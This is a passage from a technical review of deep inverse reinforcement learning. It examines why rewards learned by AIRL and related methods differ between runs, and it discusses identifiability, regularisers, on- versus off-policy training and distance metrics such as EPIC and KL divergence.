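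The amount of stored policy data affects the reward too. Without the log π term, a perfectly trained discriminator outputs

D = p_E / (p_E + p_B),

where p_E is how often a transition occurs in the demonstrations and p_B is how often it occurs in the stored data. AIRL's formula then gives a reward of ln(p_E / p_B). If the store contains only data from a policy that imitates perfectly, p_B equals p_E and the reward is 0 everywhere. A large store also contains transitions from earlier, worse policies, so the reward can still distinguish good behaviour from bad.

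But this reward depends on the history of the run. Suppose a transition makes up 2% of the demonstrations. If it makes up 1% of the stored data in one run and 0.5% in another, its reward is 0.69 in the first run and 1.39 in the second, even if both discriminators are perfect. A large store may therefore help the policy and keep the reward informative, but it may also let differences in exploration affect the final reward. None of the studies discussed here measured whether a large store makes rewards vary more or less between runs.

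In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) provide the best evidence that an effect on the reward may not show up in policy scores. They wanted rewards that hold across demonstrators with different habits. If most demonstrators happen to take the same route, an ordinary discriminator may give a high reward to the route itself instead of the goal.

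Their method keeps the demonstrators' data in separate groups and adds a penalty for each group. The penalty depends on how much the group's loss changes when the discriminator's output is multiplied by a number w slightly different from 1. It is close to zero if w = 1 minimises the group's loss, and large if a larger or smaller w would give a lower loss. The penalty therefore favours features that identify good behaviour equally well in every group.

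In a grid world where the demonstrators took three paths with unequal frequency, the ordinary reward overfitted to the demonstrated paths, while the penalised reward reflected all the paths. Ovinnikov and colleagues then tested the method on five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations each. They learned a reward, froze it, and trained new SAC policies on it after changing the robot's body mass. The table shows the true returns for AIRL rewards, averaged over five seeds. The smoothness penalty is a gradient penalty.

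| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 | 3,168 |
| Walker2d | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 | 4,774 |

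The invariance penalty barely changed the returns of the generator policies, so those returns alone would have given little reason to use it. But on Walker2d, a policy trained from scratch on the unpenalised reward achieved nothing, while one trained on the penalised reward earned more than the demonstrator.

Orsini and colleagues reran their best settings with 30 seeds and found that regularisers made little or no difference to imitation on four tasks, Walker2d, Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah. On all four, the new policies in the table had a much lower average return without a penalty. A regulariser can therefore seem unnecessary for the generator policy but still be essential for the reward.

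Part of this gap may come from the learning rate. Ovinnikov and colleagues started at 0.0003, 300 times the rate that worked best for unregularised discriminators in the 2021 sweep. A discriminator with a lower learning rate might have produced a better reward without any penalty.

The advantage of the invariance penalty over the smoothness penalty is less certain. The researchers tried four non-zero strengths of the invariance penalty but only two of the smoothness penalty, and chose the best strength of each separately for each robot. If all six settings were equally good, the best of four would still beat the best of two in two-thirds of comparisons. This could explain the invariance penalty's small lead on HalfCheetah, though its large lead on Humanoid is hard to explain this way.

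The ± figures are for returns, so they don't show whether the penalty also makes the rewards from different runs agree more closely.

### On-policy or off-policy learning

The 2021 sweep favours off-policy algorithms because they need fewer environment steps. But to transfer a reward, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) recommends using on-policy PPO while AIRL recovers the reward, then off-policy SAC to train a new policy on the finished reward.

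They first argue that the environment is rarely the reason an AIRL reward transfers badly. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, and I the identity matrix. Their condition is that the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, so any function of the state whose expected value at the next step always equals its current value must be constant. They use random matrix theory to show that this condition almost always holds in large environments if the transition probabilities are random.

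The condition doesn't seem to be enough to recover the reward. If a robot moves at random whichever button it presses, P can easily satisfy the condition, but every reward explains the robot's behaviour equally well. The proof starts from an equation that must hold for each action separately, but then averages over actions. It also finds the possible differences in value by setting the difference between the two rewards to zero, which is close to assuming the result.

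The random matrices also differ from most physical environments because they let almost every state lead directly to every other. Zhang and colleagues allow for some obstacles, but a robot in a maze can reach only nearby positions in one step. If an agent on a ring of 900 positions steps left or right with equal probability, P − I still has the required rank, but its smallest non-zero singular value is about 0.00002, whereas under the theorem all the non-zero values are close to 1. Small errors in the learned values could then hide large differences between states.

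Zhang and colleagues argue against off-policy learning because of its variance. When data come from an old policy, an algorithm can correct for this by weighting each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies. They argue that this ratio adds variance to the updates, while in pure on-policy learning it is always 1. But the usual version of SAC doesn't use the ratio when it trains its value estimates. The formula they use for the variance of a product also requires the ratio and the rest of the update to be independent, which they don't establish. And noisier policy updates don't necessarily make the learned rewards less accurate.

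The experiments are better evidence than the theory. Zhang and colleagues combined each way of learning the reward with each way of training the new policy, using five seeds. They tested three changes of maze and two changes to a four-legged robot, such as doubling the length of its legs. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC did best overall, and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. The new policies did poorly whenever the reward had been learned with SAC, whichever algorithm trained them, which suggests that the problem lay in the reward.

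This result doesn't prove that off-policy learning caused the difference. Orsini and colleagues had already found that AIRL's log π term works badly with SAC. AIRL's discriminator uses the current policy's action probabilities and assumes that its negative examples come from that policy. If some of them come from SAC's stored data from earlier policies, the assumption fails and f no longer converges to the demonstrator's action probabilities. Giving the discriminator only fresh data while SAC continues to learn from stored data would test this explanation.

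It is also unclear which reward the new policies received. The theory concerns g, the part of AIRL's score that depends only on the state, but the printed algorithm uses ln D − ln(1 − D) as the reward, which also includes the shaping term and the old policy's probabilities.

Off-policy learning can still produce a reward that works in a changed environment, at least with a suitable regulariser. Ovinnikov and colleagues used SAC to recover rewards for five simulated robots. Without a penalty, the AIRL rewards failed on Walker2d and Hopper, as Zhang and colleagues would expect. With a penalty, new policies matched or exceeded the demonstrator on four of the five.

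PPO seems the safer choice for recovering the reward with standard AIRL, though it will probably take more environment steps. It is unknown whether PPO also reduces the spread of learned rewards between runs, because Zhang and colleagues report returns but not distances between rewards.

### Choosing settings without the true reward

All these studies used the true reward to decide which settings were good, but people who need IRL usually don't have the true reward. This makes it hard to choose settings such as the strength of the invariance penalty. Ovinnikov and colleagues found that the right strength depends strongly on the data and the environment, and they had no automatic way to choose it.

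Tuning on a synthetic task and reusing the settings on human demonstrations is a risky workaround, as the reversal in the door and hammer tasks suggests. Even with the same simulated hand and the same door, tuning on a trained agent's demonstrations would have selected the reward formula and discriminator inputs that were less suitable for human demonstrations.

The discriminator's accuracy isn't a reliable guide either. An output near 0.5 may mean the policy imitates well, but a discriminator that is too small or learns too slowly gives the same output. Predicting the demonstrator's actions in new episodes is a better test of behaviour, but it doesn't determine which reward to choose. In Kim and colleagues' crossing game, SC-AIRL predicted people's actions better than standard AIRL, but its rewards were less consistent between seeds.

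A stricter test is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and compare that policy's behaviour with held-out demonstrations. This doesn't require knowing the true reward. It would have exposed the AIRL rewards in PointMaze, where the generator policies looked fine but the retrained policies failed. The test takes a lot of compute, because every configuration needs at least one more reinforcement learning run, and preferably several in case one fails by chance. It also can't check how the reward will work in a changed environment without demonstrations from that environment.

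Several configurations may pass this test and still give different rewards. Reporting seeds from only one of them would leave out the variation that comes from the settings. Running two or three seeds for each passing configuration would let researchers compare the distances between rewards from the same configuration with the distances between rewards from different configurations.

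## How much would the rewards differ even with perfect training?

Even with unlimited demonstrations and an optimiser that always finds the best fit, two runs could return different rewards, because more than one reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. We call this part of the spread the *ambiguity*, and its size depends on what we can assume about the demonstrator.

### A demonstrator who follows a known rule

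The reward is least ambiguous when the demonstrator follows the softmax rule of maximum-entropy IRL exactly, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus. Suppose also that we know the discount factor, the dynamics and λ, and that the demonstrations cover every state well enough to determine the policy π exactly.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit such a policy. Pick any function v of the state. There is then exactly one reward for which π is the optimal softmax policy and v(s) is the value of each state:

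f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′ and the sum runs over all next states.

One half of the proof shows that every reward that fits π must have the form above. An optimal softmax policy satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and writing out Q and solving for the reward gives that formula.

The other half shows that any v will do. Choose v, compute f from it, and let V be the value function that f really has. With g = (V − v)/λ, the equation for V becomes

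exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γ Σ T(s′|s,a) g(s′)).

The right-hand side is an average over actions, and none of its terms can exceed exp(γ max g). At the state where g is largest, this means max g ≤ γ max g. Since γ is less than 1, max g can't be positive. By the same argument at the state where g is smallest, min g can't be negative. So g is zero everywhere, and V equals v.

Two rewards that fit the same policy therefore differ only by a shaping term averaged over the possible next states. With n states and k actions, a reward is a table of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n of the reward's numbers remain free. In the three-room corridor with two buttons, three of the six numbers are free.

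These free numbers can change how a person would describe the demonstrator's motives. Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a|s), which describes someone who enjoys each action for its own sake and never looks ahead. Another choice of v describes someone who puts up with every step to reach a distant goal. The two would behave identically in the environment where we watched the demonstrator.

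### Places the demonstrator never visits

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) drop the assumption that the demonstrator visits every state-action pair. They prove that two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when they differ by a shaping term plus any values on pairs the demonstrator never visits. Their proof covers fixed-length tasks and allows continuous states and actions.

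A softmax policy gives every action some probability, so with finitely many states, the theorem's unvisited pairs are only those in states that can't be reached from the starting point, such as a room without a door. The reward in that room can't affect behaviour unless somebody builds a door, after which two rewards that had fitted equally well may lead to different behaviour.

Real demonstrations are finite, so they also miss many pairs that are merely unlikely. An action whose Q-value is 10λ below that of the best action has a probability of at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The typical participant in the crossing game visited only about 4,500 states in the training data. If an action never appears in that participant's data, it is probably bad, but we can't tell whether it is 10λ or 20λ worse than the best one.

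More demonstrations reduce the error in the part of the reward that behaviour reveals, but they don't reduce the ambiguity. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Four times as many demonstrations would halve the bound on the error. This error measure ignores any change in the weights that leaves behaviour the same.

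### A demonstrator who is merely optimal

If we know only that the demonstrator acts optimally, we lose the information its mistakes would give us about the reward. Suppose the robot in the corridor follows a softmax rule with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Under the room-3 reward, it presses "right" 67% of the time in room 1, 85% in room 2 and 74% in room 3. Under the button reward, it presses "right" 73% of the time in every room. We could tell these rewards apart with enough demonstrations, but not if the robot never made a mistake, because it would then press "right" every time under both.

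In the softmax case, the demonstrations determine how much better "right" is than "left" in each room, which gives three equations for six numbers. An optimal demonstrator shows only that "right" is at least as good as "left", which gives three inequalities instead. All six numbers can vary as long as they satisfy these inequalities.

The rewards that satisfy such inequalities form the *feasible reward set*. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write it as a linear program, a set of linear conditions that standard software can solve. They require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which removes the freedom of scale. A reward r is then feasible if some function v satisfies two conditions:

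- v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≥ r(s,a) for every state and action, so that no policy can earn more than v promises;
- the demonstrator's expected return under r equals the average of v over the starting states, so that the demonstrator earns all that v promises.

A constant reward always meets both conditions, because every policy earns the same under it. Cao and colleagues also suggest rewarding the demonstrated action in each state and giving 0 for every other action. They let the amount differ freely between states, but not all amounts meet the conditions. If the demonstrated action earns 0.01 per step in one state and 1 per step in a neighbouring state, moving to the neighbour may earn more than copying the demonstrator. Using the same amount in every state always meets the conditions, and in the corridor it gives the button reward.

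Much therefore depends on the softmax assumption, which may be wrong. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that people don't follow this idealised model. Their results also hold for a broader family of rules in which another strongly convex function replaces the entropy bonus, but the researcher must still know which rule applies. If a person's mistakes follow some other pattern, a softmax model will treat that pattern as information about the reward, and every run may produce the same error.

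### Six starting points, one policy

Cao and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates ambiguity from most other sources of spread. They generated a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions and a random true reward, then computed the optimal softmax policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and λ = 1. They gave a learning program the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error.

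The program adjusted a table of rewards R and a table of values v to minimise the squared difference between the given policy and

exp(R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s)).

Training ran for 2,000 steps from each of six random initialisations. The loss quickly fell close to zero, and the policy implied by the learned reward differed from the true policy by amounts on the order of 0.0001. The learned rewards still did not match the true reward.

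Next, the researchers added a second policy, optimal for the same reward with a discount factor of 0.25. They started from the same six initialisations and again ran 2,000 steps, with a somewhat higher learning rate. The loss again fell close to zero, but this time the program consistently recovered the true reward, up to an added constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as before.

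The second half is a control for the first. If poor optimisation had caused the errors with one policy, the same optimiser should have produced errors with two policies as well. It succeeded once the data contained enough information, so the earlier errors must have come mainly from information missing from the data.

The result also depends on the starting point. The program adjusts 60 numbers, 50 in R and 10 in v, but the loss depends only on the 50 sums inside the exponential. R and v can therefore change together in 10 independent directions without affecting the loss. Plain gradient descent never moves in these directions, so each run keeps its starting position along them. Adam, the variant the researchers used, can drift along them, but nothing in the loss pulls it towards the true reward.

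All the rewards explain the behaviour equally well, but the differences between them are harmless only while the discount factor stays at 0.95. Most of the other candidates predict different behaviour from the true reward at 0.25, which is why the second policy made it possible to identify the true reward.

The experiment doesn't show how large the ambiguity would be in deep IRL. Cao and colleagues plotted the errors against the true reward but did not report distances between the six runs. Their reward table also has a separate entry for every state and action, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Sharing weights could make runs more alike by ruling out some rewards, or less alike by adding sources of training error.

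### What EPIC counts as a difference

EPIC fully removes shaping only from rewards that take the actual next state as an input. The reward in the six-initialisation experiment depended only on the state and action, so EPIC would treat some of the ambiguity left by a softmax demonstrator as a real difference between rewards.

The resulting distance can be very large. For example, the corridor's room-3 reward can be shaped with potentials of 0, 5 and 10 for the three rooms, or with 0, −5 and −10. If both shaped rewards are tables with one value for each combination of room and button, the EPIC distance between them is 0.98, using uniform distributions over rooms and buttons. Yet both rewards lead to the same optimal policy in the corridor, and to the same softmax policy. With still larger potentials, the distance would approach 1.

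Training is unlikely to produce such extreme potentials by chance, but the example shows that a large EPIC distance between two runs doesn't prove that either fitted the demonstrations badly. The table lists the kinds of ambiguity and how EPIC treats them.

| Two rewards that fit equally well differ in | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| Positive scale, when λ is unknown or the demonstrator is merely optimal | 0 |
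| Shaping, with the real next state as an input | 0 |
| Shaping stored by state and action | Up to nearly 1 |
| Values in states that nobody can reach | Positive if the comparison uses those states |
| The reason for acting, such as the room-3 reward and the button reward | 0.38 in the corridor |

A STARC metric computed with the training dynamics gives a distance of 0 for the first four rows but a positive distance for the last, because the two rewards in that row have the same best policy but rank other policies differently.

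### How the algorithm chooses

When the demonstrations don't determine the reward, some part of the algorithm does. In the tabular experiment it was the initialisation, which differs between runs and so makes the learned rewards vary. Other parts of an algorithm resolve the ambiguity the same way in every run.

A penalty on the size of the reward is one example. In the tabular experiment, only one choice of v minimizes the sum of the squared rewards, so with perfect training, a very small penalty on that sum would lead all six runs to the same reward. But the data would contain no more information about the true reward than before, and there is no reason for the true reward to be the smallest one.

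The learned reward can also depend on the software used to solve a linear program. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues warn that a solver given only the feasibility conditions may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. Two researchers with identical data could therefore get different rewards if they used different solvers.

They suggest deliberately choosing the feasible reward that creates the largest gap in return between the average demonstrator and a clearly worse baseline policy, such as random behaviour. This rules out constant rewards, though several rewards may tie for the largest gap. They also suggest a penalty that makes unobserved actions look strictly worse than observed ones. This is a sensible guess about a skilled demonstrator, but it is untested because nobody saw what the unobserved actions would have led to.

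In deep IRL, the network determines the rewards that the demonstrations leave open. Its output usually changes gradually with its input, so states near the demonstrated ones get similar rewards, while rewards for states far away depend on how the fitted function extrapolates. Architecture and regularisation affect this extrapolation in every run, and the random starting weights can change it from one run to the next.

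In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that maximum-entropy methods overfit to the demonstrations and give little useful guidance in states that the demonstrations don't cover. Their method changes the reward so that a policy trained on it imitates the demonstrations better, rather than just raising the reward around the demonstrations. It had more than twice the success rate of the baselines in difficult tests of generalisation. Ovinnikov and colleagues (2024) learned AIRL rewards without a penalty, and these failed on two robots with altered body masses, possibly because of the same weakness.

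Both results measure how well policies succeed, not how far apart the rewards are. But they suggest that methods that all imitate well can fill the gaps in very different ways, some much more useful than others.

### Adding environments and demonstrators

Demonstrations under different conditions can remove ambiguity that more demonstrations of the same kind can't. Cao and colleagues proved that two softmax demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics can determine that reward up to a constant. Each demonstrator's policy gives a formula for the reward that includes its own unknown value function. The two formulas must agree for every state and action, which usually leaves only one solution, apart from the constant.

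Rolland and colleagues turned this into a condition that a computer can check. With n states, the two value functions contain 2n unknown numbers. For each action a, the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ are placed side by side, where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. These pairs are then stacked into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is one less than the number of unknowns because no behaviour can reveal the constant.

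The condition held in all 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held on a 10 × 10 grid where moves sometimes went to a random neighbouring square, when one demonstrator had a 40% chance of such a move and another had a 20% chance. It held on this grid too when the demonstrators differed only in their discount factors.

Even when the condition holds exactly, small errors in the estimated policies turn into large errors in the reward if the matrix is close to having a lower rank. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how sensitive the solution is to such errors. Errors in the estimated dynamics can also make a deficient matrix look as if it had the required rank. According to Rolland and colleagues, the rank test is safe if the matrix's second-smallest singular value is greater than ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error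 in each transition matrix and k is the number of actions.

### When no number of demonstrators is enough

Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many demonstrators we watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an *exogenous variable*, such as the weather, which changes over time but isn't influenced by the agent or the rest of the environment. A delivery robot might receive a bonus on sunny days, but it can't make the sun shine, so the bonus doesn't affect its choices. One run could learn a large bonus for sunshine and another could learn a penalty, and both would predict the robot's behaviour perfectly.

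Rolland and colleagues built a grid world with 400 states in which wind pushes the agent in a random direction. Demonstrators who faced different wind patterns narrowed down the reward, but after the first four, more demonstrators added nothing, even though the reward was still ambiguous. A policy trained on the recovered reward was nevertheless optimal under a new wind pattern. Any reward that fits the old demonstrators leads to an optimal policy in a new environment if a demonstrator there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

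Assumptions about the form of the reward can remove ambiguity as well. Rolland and colleagues also studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. The model has 400 states, so identifying the reward from two demonstrators required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552, which left 247 numbers free besides the constant. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same two demonstrators were enough to determine it exactly. This works only if the reward is in fact a weighted sum of those quantities. People usually choose a neural network to avoid such assumptions, so they can't reduce the ambiguity this way.

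### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

It can be difficult to find two optimal demonstrators who share a reward but discount the future differently. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues describe a method that allows suboptimal demonstrators. The researcher states how far from optimal each demonstrator could be, and the method keeps only the rewards consistent with all of these limits. Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set of rewards, and it never wrongly removes one if the limits are correct.

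A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if

ε < α / |Z|,

where ε is that demonstrator's stated distance from optimal, α is the share of discounted time that they spend on state-action pairs nobody has visited before, and |Z| is the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited. If the earlier ones visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time elsewhere, ε must be below 0.002, on the scale where all rewards add up to 1. This is strict, but the set may also shrink when the condition fails.

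Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested the idea on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew only one portal, so none was close to optimal. They measured how much worse the truly optimal policy scored under the learned reward than the best policy for that reward. Averaged over 20 random maps, this gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For a maximum-entropy method that fitted all the demonstrations together, the gap barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

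A small gap doesn't mean that the learned reward resembles the true one, though. A constant reward would have a gap of exactly zero. The rule for choosing a reward excludes constants here, but other poor rewards could still have small gaps. The published results also only measure variation between different maps, so the experiment shows that different demonstrators can rule out wrong rewards, but not how closely two solutions for the same map would agree.

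## How much does training noise add, and how can it be told apart?

If training were perfect, two runs would differ only because of the ambiguity. Real training adds noise, but a limited search found no study that measures how much of the variation between deep IRL runs comes from it. There is evidence about where the noise comes from, much of it from neighbouring fields, and several tests could show how much the noise matters.

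### How noise reaches the reward

In an adversarial method, the policy and the discriminator train towards opposite goals, so they can circle around the solution without reaching it. For example, if one learner changes a number x to lower the product xy, and another changes a number y to raise it, the solution is x = y = 0. From any other starting point, x and y circle around the solution, or spiral outwards if the steps are large. If y were the learned reward, its value would depend on when training stopped, but its average over a full circle would be 0, the correct value.

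*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves that whenever two learners are both "no-regret", the average of all the strategies they have used approaches the solution. A no-regret learner does as well in the long run as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and deep IRL programs usually save the last reward, not an average.

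*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) identifies another problem with GAIL. Training is meant to end with a policy identical to the demonstrator's and a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere. The discriminator would stay there, but its constant output gives the policy no reason to prefer any action, so the entropy bonus pulls the policy towards random behaviour. The paper proves that GAIL therefore can't converge to this point, even with unlimited data and network capacity. The pull is the same in every run, so it isn't noise, but it leaves the runs with no natural stopping point.

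AIRL may avoid this problem because its reward already includes the entropy bonus, so at its optimum the demonstrator's own policy maximises the reward.

The discriminator can be unreliable even when the policy doesn't change. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to walk with AMP (adversarial motion priors), a method similar to GAIL that learns from recorded motions. They froze the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the frozen policy varied widely between rollouts, though less when the policy had been trained for longer. The discriminator only learns to separate the demonstrations from the current policy's data, so its output for anything else is arbitrary.

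In another test, they retrained the discriminator against a frozen policy. It separated the two kinds of data perfectly within 75 iterations, and its output for the policy's motions fell towards zero. The final reward can therefore depend on how many discriminator updates follow the last policy update. Both tests measure variation within a run, not between seeds.

Their own method, NEAR, learns the reward from the demonstrations before policy training begins, so the policy can't affect it. Yet in five of six tasks, the error in the humanoid's pose varied more between NEAR's five runs than between AMP's. For running, the standard deviation was 0.17 m for NEAR and 0.01 m for AMP. A reward that stays fixed during policy training doesn't guarantee consistent policies, so variation between policies is a poor guide to variation between rewards.

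The policy's updates are also noisy. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) took policies trained with PPO on a known reward and applied a single update to each, using one of 10,000 different minibatches. The standard deviation of the resulting returns was 106 for Ant and 799 for Walker2d. In an adversarial method, this noise would also reach the discriminator.

This sensitivity can also occur without a discriminator. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) found that in behavioural cloning, returns jumped between neighbouring training steps while the loss changed smoothly. A learned reward may still be changing when training is stopped, so the saved version can depend on the stopping point. Adversarial imitation still has a reputation for instability, according to *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025).

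### Are the starting weights to blame?

*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) tested this explanation in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. The agents learned to control simulated bodies from images, in five tasks with unusually high variance. In some tasks, most of the variance came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered.

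For each task, they prepared ten starting points, each a combination of initial weights and early experience that the agent collected with random actions. They trained two runs from each starting point, with independent random draws from then on. The scores of the two runs in a pair were almost uncorrelated. If some starting points had been lucky and others unlucky, the paired runs would have tended to succeed or fail together.

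In the failed runs, the actions were instead stuck at the limits of the allowed range, where the gradient almost disappears. Normalising the features in the policy network's last hidden layer helped, and a combination of such fixes reduced the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by a factor of more than three, so at least some training noise is avoidable. In 2026, Jabs and colleagues also reduced the scatter after a single update by 75% on Walker2d, but the same change increased it on HalfCheetah.

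These results don't rule out an effect of starting weights, because a correlation based on only ten pairs has a standard error of about 0.3. Training can also amplify small differences so much that any one source of randomness produces the full spread. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that in fully trained neural networks, varying only one of three sources of randomness gave as much variance as varying all three. In that situation, fixing the starting weights wouldn't reduce the spread, even though varying them alone would produce all of it.

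Starting weights may also matter more for a learned reward than for a policy's score. In the tabular experiment with six initialisations, the runs reached almost the same policy, but the learned rewards still showed traces of their starting points, which a comparison of scores can't detect.

### Three actions in one state

A small example shows the difference between a fitting error and ambiguity. An expert chooses one of three actions, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the episode ends. The expert follows the softmax rule with λ = 1. The table compares these rewards with four sets that training runs might return. The misfit is how much lower the log-probability of the expert's choices is, on average, under the run's model than under the true model. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

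| Rewards | Choice probabilities | Misfit (nats) | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (true) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.4, 0.9, 0 | 0.761, 0.170, 0.069 | 0.024 | 0.99 |
| 1.6, 1.1, 0 | 0.553, 0.335, 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.98 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.160 | 1 |

The reward (5, 4, 3) fits exactly as well as the true one, and no number of demonstrations could distinguish them. The reward (2.4, 0.9, 0) has a fitting error that better training could remove if there are plenty of demonstrations.

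Now add a second state that the expert never enters, again with three actions. Two runs both learn rewards of (2, 1, 0) in the first state, but in the second state one learns (3, 0, 0) and the other learns (0, 0, 3). They fit the demonstrations equally well, so the difference between them is ambiguity. The correlation between their rewards is 1 in the visited state but −0.125 over both states.

### Keeping the most likely reward

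Some programs train from many starting points and keep the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, used 30 random initialisations in two small grid worlds, with both linear rewards and small neural networks. After each observed action, their program updated all 30 candidates and returned the one with the highest likelihood. The returned reward's correlation with the true reward rose as observations accumulated. Li and Burdick didn't report how much the 30 candidates differed.

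This selection helps when some runs get stuck in a poor local optimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that in a random environment, the likelihood loss for a maximum-entropy model is generally not convex, so it may have several local minima. Adversarial methods build on the min-max form of the problem, which is convex in the reward but not necessarily in the weights of a neural network, so local minima are possible there too.

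Choosing the run with the highest likelihood can't resolve ambiguity. In the three-action example, (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) have the same likelihood, so the choice between them would depend on rounding errors. Multi-start training is therefore useful as a test. If researchers repeated the whole selection several times, the worst fitting errors would disappear but the ambiguity would remain. If the selected rewards varied almost as much as those from single runs, that would suggest that poor local optima contribute little to the variation.

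### Comparing fit on new demonstrations

A more direct test measures how well each run predicts held-out demonstrations. A clear difference in fit means at least one run has a fitting error. Detecting small differences takes a lot of data. In the example, (2.4, 0.9, 0) predicts choices worse than the true reward by 0.024 nats per choice, and it takes about 360 new choices for this gap to reach twice its standard error.

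Equal fit is weaker evidence of ambiguity than it seems, because two rewards can fit the demonstrations about equally well and still predict different behavior. The rewards (2.4, 0.9, 0) and (1.6, 1.1, 0) have almost the same misfit, but the first predicts the first action 76% of the time, which is too high, and the second predicts it 55% of the time, which is too low. Researchers should therefore compare the runs' predictions with each other as well as with the demonstrations.

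The predictions should come from policies retrained on the frozen reward. Training several policies on each reward would show how much the retraining itself adds to the differences. Skalse and colleagues also point out that accuracy on a test set only covers situations like those in the data. A policy that optimises the reward may reach situations unlike them.

### Measuring only what the data determine

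Another approach is to use a distance that ignores differences between rewards that the demonstrations can't distinguish. A STARC metric comes close, but it still counts differences in unvisited states. It also ignores scale, even when the entropy weight is known and the wrong scale causes a fitting error. For example, (4, 2, 0) has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, although its misfit of 0.160 nats is the largest in the table.

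For a softmax demonstrator, a better choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if some reward in the model explains the demonstrator exactly, a given reward's expected loss exceeds the minimum by the entropy weight times a KL divergence. This divergence compares the distribution of the demonstrator's trajectories with that of the given reward's softmax-optimal policy.

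Measured between two runs, the same divergence counts only differences in behaviour. The rewards (2.4, 0.9, 0) and (1.6, 1.1, 0) are 0.094 nats apart, about four times as far as either is from the expert. If two runs have a large EPIC distance but a divergence near zero, the demonstrations couldn't have distinguished them. If the distance and the divergence are both large, at least one run fits poorly. The divergence depends on the softmax assumption, though, and a badly trained policy could make two equivalent rewards look different.

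When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the weights can change without affecting behaviour in the directions where the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these directions are the same for every setting of the weights, so the squared distance between two runs' weights splits exactly into a part along them and a part across them. To apply this to a neural network, researchers could freeze all but its last layer and give every run the same frozen layers, but this would leave out any spread that comes from learning those layers.

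A simpler check is to compare the runs' rewards separately on visited and unvisited transitions. If the runs agree only on visited transitions, ambiguity is a likely explanation, but noise could produce the same pattern because a network's errors are often larger where it has little data. Disagreement on visited transitions can also come from ambiguity if the rewards differ by shaping.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar pattern outside IRL. Changing the starting weights or the order of the data didn't affect the models' accuracy on familiar inputs, but either change affected how they behaved on unfamiliar ones.

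### Varying several random sources together

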